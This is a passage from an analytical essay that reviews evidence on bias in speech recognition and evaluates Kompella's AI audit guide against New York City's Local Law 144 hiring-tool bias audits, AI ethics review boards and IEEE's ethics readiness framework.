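Amazon's test is the most informative because it compared extra data with an alternative. In *Toward Fairness in Speech Recognition*, Dheram, Ramakrishnan and colleagues (2022) identified a group of American postcodes where the company's voice assistant performed poorly. Recordings from those areas made up 0.8 percent of the training data. Raising their share to 9 percent reduced the relative gap in error rates by 17.9 percent. The researchers also kept the original mix of data and gave the model each recording's postcode group as an input. That reduced the gap by 31.6 percent, and combining the two methods did no better. Kompella's remedy of extra data works, but it left most of the gap in place in all three projects.

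The choice of added data also matters. When Kolluri and colleagues trained their shrunken models further on general English recordings, every group's error rate fell, but the ratio between Black and Asian speakers' error rates widened. The transcripts need attention too. Amazon had three people transcribe each clip independently, and all three disagreed on 26 percent of the clips from the poorly served areas, compared with 17 percent elsewhere. If transcribers misunderstand a dialect, adding recordings will add their mistakes to the training data and to the transcripts that developers use to measure errors.

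Kompella offers no evidence for his second remedy, more varied teams. In a poster also titled *Racial Disparities in Automated Speech Recognition*, Koenecke similarly recommends more inclusive institutions, but doesn't present this as a finding. None of the experiments above compared teams, so they can't show whether a varied team builds a fairer system.

It could still plausibly help. Metzger and colleagues reviewed how developers had tested the 16 systems in their study in English, and found that only 12 of 61 evaluations took any account of different accents. A team member whose family the software regularly misunderstands might have asked for more. But that person would need enough influence to change the tests, and couldn't represent every accent missing from the team. A company can get the same tests more reliably by requiring error rates for each group before release, whoever is on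 the team. Kompella doesn't ask for this in his column or his 2019 design, although Koenecke and colleagues recommended that developers regularly measure and publish their progress.

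## Audits, ethics boards and accountability

In his audit guide for TechTarget, Kompella asks companies to measure bias. The guide is undated, but he calls the European Union's AI Act "newly enacted" and warns that American federal guidance could change under the Trump administration, so he probably wrote it in late 2024 or 2025. He defines an AI audit as a structured process for evaluating a system's design, algorithms, data, development and operation. He says the auditor should find out whether the system is reliable, whether people understand it well enough, whether it discriminates and whether it complies with the law.

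### Seven steps through a hiring model

Kompella divides the audit into seven steps. The auditor first settles the purpose of the audit, the systems it covers and the risks to look for. Second, the auditor collects documents that describe how the model works, what it is for and who uses it. Third, the auditor traces the training data, checks that the company had the right to use it, and looks for privacy violations and for imbalances that could cause bias. If a company's hiring model rejects one in twenty qualified men and one in five qualified women, this third step would reveal any shortage of women among past hires.

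The fourth step covers how developers built and released the model. The auditor examines the type of algorithm, checks whether anyone monitors its performance after release, and looks for variables that stand in for sex or race. A model that isn't given an applicant's sex might still score applicants lower for career breaks, which more women than men take to raise children. In the fifth step, the auditor reads any complaints, confirms that the company tells users about its AI, tests privacy and security and, where the use requires it, measures bias. Measuring bias would show how many men and women the model rejected, but not how many of them were qualified. In the sixth step, the auditor checks that the system complies with the relevant laws. Finally, the auditor reports the problems and the evidence for them, and works with the people responsible to plan improvements.

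For generative AI, Kompella adds checks on intellectual property, false output, disclosure of AI-made content, privacy and security, but he doesn't explain how to carry them out. If the hiring department used a language model to summarise CVs, an auditor could compare a sample of summaries with the originals and count the invented qualifications. Intellectual property would be harder to check, because the supplier holds the training data.

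The guide helps auditors decide where to look more than what counts as a failure. It calls for "relevant fairness metrics" but doesn't specify which ones, how large a gap is acceptable or how many cases to test, so two auditors could follow all seven steps and still reach different verdicts on the same model. Kompella refers readers to existing frameworks from accounting, IT and government, and to CapAI, an Oxford University tool for assessing systems against the AI Act. He says the criteria should suit the occasion for the audit, such as a release, an incident, a merger or an insurer's decision about a risk.

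### An audit team inside the company

Kompella suggests that a company appoint its own AI auditor or audit team to work with AI, IT, risk, legal and business staff. He compares the team to a finance department's internal auditors, who review the company's work and help it prepare for outside audits. He argues that vendors benefit too, because public agencies and companies increasingly ask for audit reports when they buy AI products, though he gives no figures for this demand.

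Kompella's comparison leaves out what protects internal auditors in finance from the people they check. These auditors usually report to a committee of the board of directors, which makes it harder for a finance manager to suppress their findings. Kompella doesn't say whom the AI audit team should report to. He also wants the team to lead the plan for improvement, so at the next audit it would be judging its own work. A company could avoid both problems by leaving the improvements to the developers and sending the audit report to the directors.

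Kompella also sat on a committee of IEEE, an international association of engineers. IEEE's *Ethically Aligned Design for Business* makes a more ambitious comparison, between AI audits and independent audits of a company's financial statements. Financial auditors have agreed standards, rules on independence and access to the company's books. AI auditors have much less to work with, as New York City's law on hiring tools shows.

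### Outside auditors in New York

New York City's Local Law 144 took effect in July 2023. The city Public Advocate's *Artificially Inevitable* (2026) describes it as the first of its kind in the country. An employer that uses certain automated tools for hiring or promotion must have an independent auditor test them for bias every year. The employer must also publish a summary of the results and notify applicants. Fines can reach $1,500 per violation per day, according to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC's AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026).

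Kompella summarises the law too broadly, as requiring a third-party audit for AI in employment matters. The law covers a tool only if the employer relies on its output alone, gives that output more weight than any other criterion, or uses it to overrule a human judgement. Employers largely decide for themselves whether they do any of these things.

The main figure in these audits is the impact ratio, which is a group's selection rate divided by the rate of the group selected most often. *Auditing the Audits* (Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a tool that advances 50 of 100 men and 40 of 100 women, which makes the women's ratio 0.4/0.5, or 0.8. Federal regulators generally treat a ratio below four-fifths as evidence of adverse impact, though this is only a rule of thumb.

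The hiring model described above could pass this test. If every applicant were qualified, it would advance 95 percent of the men and 80 percent of the women, for a ratio of 0.84, even though it would reject women four times as often as men. The New York law doesn't set a minimum ratio. An employer whose tool scores far below four-fifths complies with that law by publishing the result, although other laws against discrimination still apply.

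Auditors have few common standards. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) observes that the city's rules largely leave auditors to decide how to access the algorithm, what evidence to collect and how to interpret it. For *Auditing Work*, Groves, Metcalf and colleagues (2024) interviewed 17 experts and practitioners involved with the law and found little agreement about what an auditor does. One organisation followed an international standard for assurance work, while others used their own codes. One auditor told them that the city said almost nothing about how to select data, so anyone acting in bad faith could easily pick records that gave "stellar results". Companies were still discussing the problem in 2026. Partnership on AI's *Four Facets of Responsible Enterprise AI Governance*, a summary of a forum it held with JPMorganChase, lists a shared understanding of standards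 among the things good governance needs.

The law requires auditors to be independent. *A Framework for Assurance Audits of Algorithmic Systems* (2024) explains that an auditor can't have helped to develop, distribute or use the tool, or have a financial interest in the organisations that did. Groves and colleagues found that in practice many auditors worked for companies they already had a relationship with, and some employers gave early audits to another of their own departments. Some auditors also sold advice to the companies they audited, and two firms said such work paid better than the audit. American law bars financial auditors from selling certain other services to the companies they audit. A similar ban for AI auditors would have a drawback, since one interviewee said that helping clients to manage their data had led to better audits.

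Access to data may be the hardest of the three problems. The law places duties on the employer, but the vendor often holds the data and may refuse to share it, citing trade secrets or a non-disclosure agreement. One auditor described having to be aggressive with a vendor to get the records. In other cases the records didn't exist. One client with no data on applicants' sex assumed an even split because the national population is about half female. Other clients had avoided collecting data on ethnicity or gender because it was sensitive, and then argued that their tools could not be biased.

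### What employers published

*Null Compliance* (2024) checked 391 employers and found audit reports from 18 and notices to applicants from 13. This doesn't prove that the rest broke the law, because some may not use such tools and others may have decided that theirs fall outside it. According to Consumer Reports' *New Research*, a company's lawyers may also consider it less risky to ignore the law than to publish an audit that shows bias, which could attract lawsuits. If they do, published audits will be more favourable than the ones that stay private.

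Even so, many of the published results were poor. Gerchick and colleagues collected all the audits they could find up to early November 2024. Of these 116 audits, 53 percent contained at least one impact ratio below 0.8. All of the low ratios came from comparisons by race, either alone or combined with sex.

The true ratios could be lower or higher, because 83 percent of the audits lacked the race or sex of some applicants. The researchers worked out how much this could matter. If a tool selected s of the n applicants known to belong to a group, and x more applicants are of unknown group, the group's real selection rate lies between two limits:

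s/(n + x) ≤ selection rate ≤ (s + x)/(n + x)

The lower limit applies if all the unknown applicants belong to the group and the tool rejected them, and the upper limit applies if they all belong to it and the tool selected them. In the example with 40 of 100 women selected, suppose another 50 applicants did not state their sex. The women's selection rate could be between 27 percent (40/150) and 60 percent (90/150). If the men's rate stays at 50 percent, the women's ratio could be between 0.53 and 1.2.

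On this assumption, 70 percent of the ratios the researchers could test might fall below 0.8. They accept that the missing applicants are unlikely to all come from one group. When they assumed instead that the missing applicants were spread across groups in the same proportions as the known ones, the figure fell to 28 percent. An employer can't tell which figure is closer to the truth without better records, so a reported ratio of 0.85 is weak reassurance when it leaves out many applicants.

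Some audits revealed even less about the tool. The law allows auditors to use test data when there are too few real applicants, and 16 percent of the reports used it. One auditor had generated applicants' scores with a random number function, which would make the groups look similar whatever the tool did. Auditors may also pool data from several employers. Reports posted by JetBlue, Citizens, Pfizer and Burlington about tools from the vendor HireVue seemed to include results from the same analyses, so applicants couldn't tell what the results were at the company they had applied to.

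### How the city enforced the law

New York City's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection, which is responsible for enforcing the law, relied mainly on complaints. The New York State Comptroller, who audits public bodies, reviewed its enforcement from July 2023 to June 2025 and called it ineffective. DLA Piper reports that 75 percent of the Comptroller's test calls to the city's hotline never reached the department. *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements*, by Timko and Schmidt, reports that one caller was told to complain to the employer. Their firm, DCI Consulting, carries out bias audits under the law and would gain from stricter enforcement.

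The department had also examined 32 companies and identified one problem. The Comptroller's staff reviewed the same companies and identified at least 17 possible violations, involving audit quality, the auditors' independence, the data and how employers posted the results. All 32 companies had published an audit, so neither review covered employers that published nothing.

The department agreed to adopt ten of the Comptroller's 13 recommendations in full and one in part. It promised to handle complaints better, consult the city's technology office and monitor whether employers renew their audits each year. But it declined to create a process for finding violations without a complaint, or to fully investigate those the Comptroller had identified. It cited limited resources and said there was no evidence of widespread non-compliance, although it was unlikely to find any with so few usable complaints.

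Enforcement may become stricter. In *Don't Try This in New York City* (November 2026), WilmerHale told clients to expect the department to be more aggressive under its new commissioner, Sam Levine, and to have more money and staff. The warning covered the department's work in general, so it is unclear how much of this effort will go toward hiring tools.

One auditor told Groves and colleagues that New York's law had prompted clients to think about responsible AI and to keep a single document describing each system. But these benefits depended on the client. Kompella's advice that every organisation should have an audit is incomplete, because audits also need a common method, complete records and someone who can act on a bad result.

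### Boards that can stop a project

An AI ethics board is a committee that reviews an organisation's AI projects and may advise on them or block them. Kompella's guide does not mention such boards. Their job differs from an audit team's. An auditor can report that the hiring model has an impact ratio of 0.84, but someone still has to decide whether that is good enough, or whether the company should use a machine to score applicants at all.

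Hadley, Blatecky and Comfort (2024), in *Investigating Algorithm Review Boards for Organizational Responsible Artificial Intelligence Governance*, interviewed 17 people who worked with AI in companies, government, universities and non-profits. Eight had a review board of some kind:

| Board | Who decides | Measure of success |
|---|---|---|
| Government | Board only advises | Not specified |
| Technology | Board only advises | Not yet chosen |
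| Health, first | Majority vote | Approvals; problems caught before release |
| Health, second | Unanimous vote | Not yet chosen |
| Health, third | The co-chairs | Registered tools; reviews and their outcomes |
| Health, fourth | Board only advises | Not specified |
| Finance, first | Consensus | Overdue findings |
| Finance, second | Consensus | No public failures |

Five of the boards could stop a project. Members included clinicians, statisticians, privacy officers and lawyers. Five boards relied on volunteers, and one of these had trouble finishing reviews on time because its members had other work. At one finance company, simple approvals could be almost instant, while complex ones took two weeks to a month. A full review at one health organisation could take more than a year.

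None of the interviewees could say what level of performance would make a board successful. Counting approvals measures how busy a board is, and a lack of public failures may mean only that nobody outside has noticed a problem. Hadley and colleagues judge boards to be among the more effective forms of internal governance, but they base this on the interviews, not on a comparison of systems with and without a board.

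Audits and boards could make up for each other's weaknesses. Audit results would give a board firmer evidence than the developers' own account, and a board with the power to block a release could act on those results. But in these interviews, only the two people from finance companies reported using external audits or impact assessments. Others said that nobody had defined what makes an audit effective, that their companies saw no need for one, or that audits cost too much. One pointed out that an audit is of little use if the company's lawyers keep it confidential.

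### Principles and daily practice

The IEEE committee offered companies a way to judge how far they had got. Its AI ethics readiness framework has four levels, which it calls lagging, basic, advanced and leading, and applies them to four areas:

| Area | At the lagging level | At the leading level |
|---|---|---|
| Training and support | Employees look for guidance on their own | Ethics is part of every role and of new employees' training |
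| Leadership | Leaders recognise AI ethics but do not make it a priority | Leaders champion it, reward ethical behaviour and set consequences for unethical behaviour |
| Metrics | General talk of principles, with no clear measures | Goals for user trust, constant user feedback and a link to revenue |
| Effect on the organisation | Isolated efforts that change little | Products change direction |

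Review boards are in the middle of the scale. The committee also wanted companies to document who should not use a product, what incidents had occurred and what ethical reviewers had said. Kompella's contribution to the paper was a statement calling for education about AI, as his 2019 article had.

The framework makes it easy to spot a company that has principles but little else. It is less reliable for comparing companies, since each one rates itself and may do so too generously. The committee presents no evidence that companies at the leading level build fairer systems. A link to revenue could also discourage a company from fixing a problem that affects only a few customers.

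There is little evidence on how companies behave, and some of it comes from firms that sell related services. Interviews by Hadley and colleagues at the research institute RTI International suggest that organisations are less likely to adopt more demanding commitments. Of the 17 organisations, 13 had a written policy or procedure, eight had a review board, two used external audits or impact assessments, and one was developing training for its staff. The researchers sought interviewees likely to be active in responsible AI, so organisations in general may do less. Thirteen interviewees described a conflict between responsible AI and profit, often because reviews slow development.

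*Organizations Continue Their Journey Toward Holistic, Proactive Responsible AI* (2025) found that some teams generally had more comprehensive practices than others. Leone, Beccue and colleagues, who wrote it, work for the research arm of Informa TechTarget, which also published Kompella's guide.

The IEEE committee cites a more encouraging figure from an older survey, conducted in 2019 by the consultancy Capgemini, of 1,580 executives at large organisations in ten countries. In that survey, 41 percent of senior executives said they had abandoned an AI system after someone raised an ethical issue. The survey doesn't show how many other systems stayed in use after a similar complaint.
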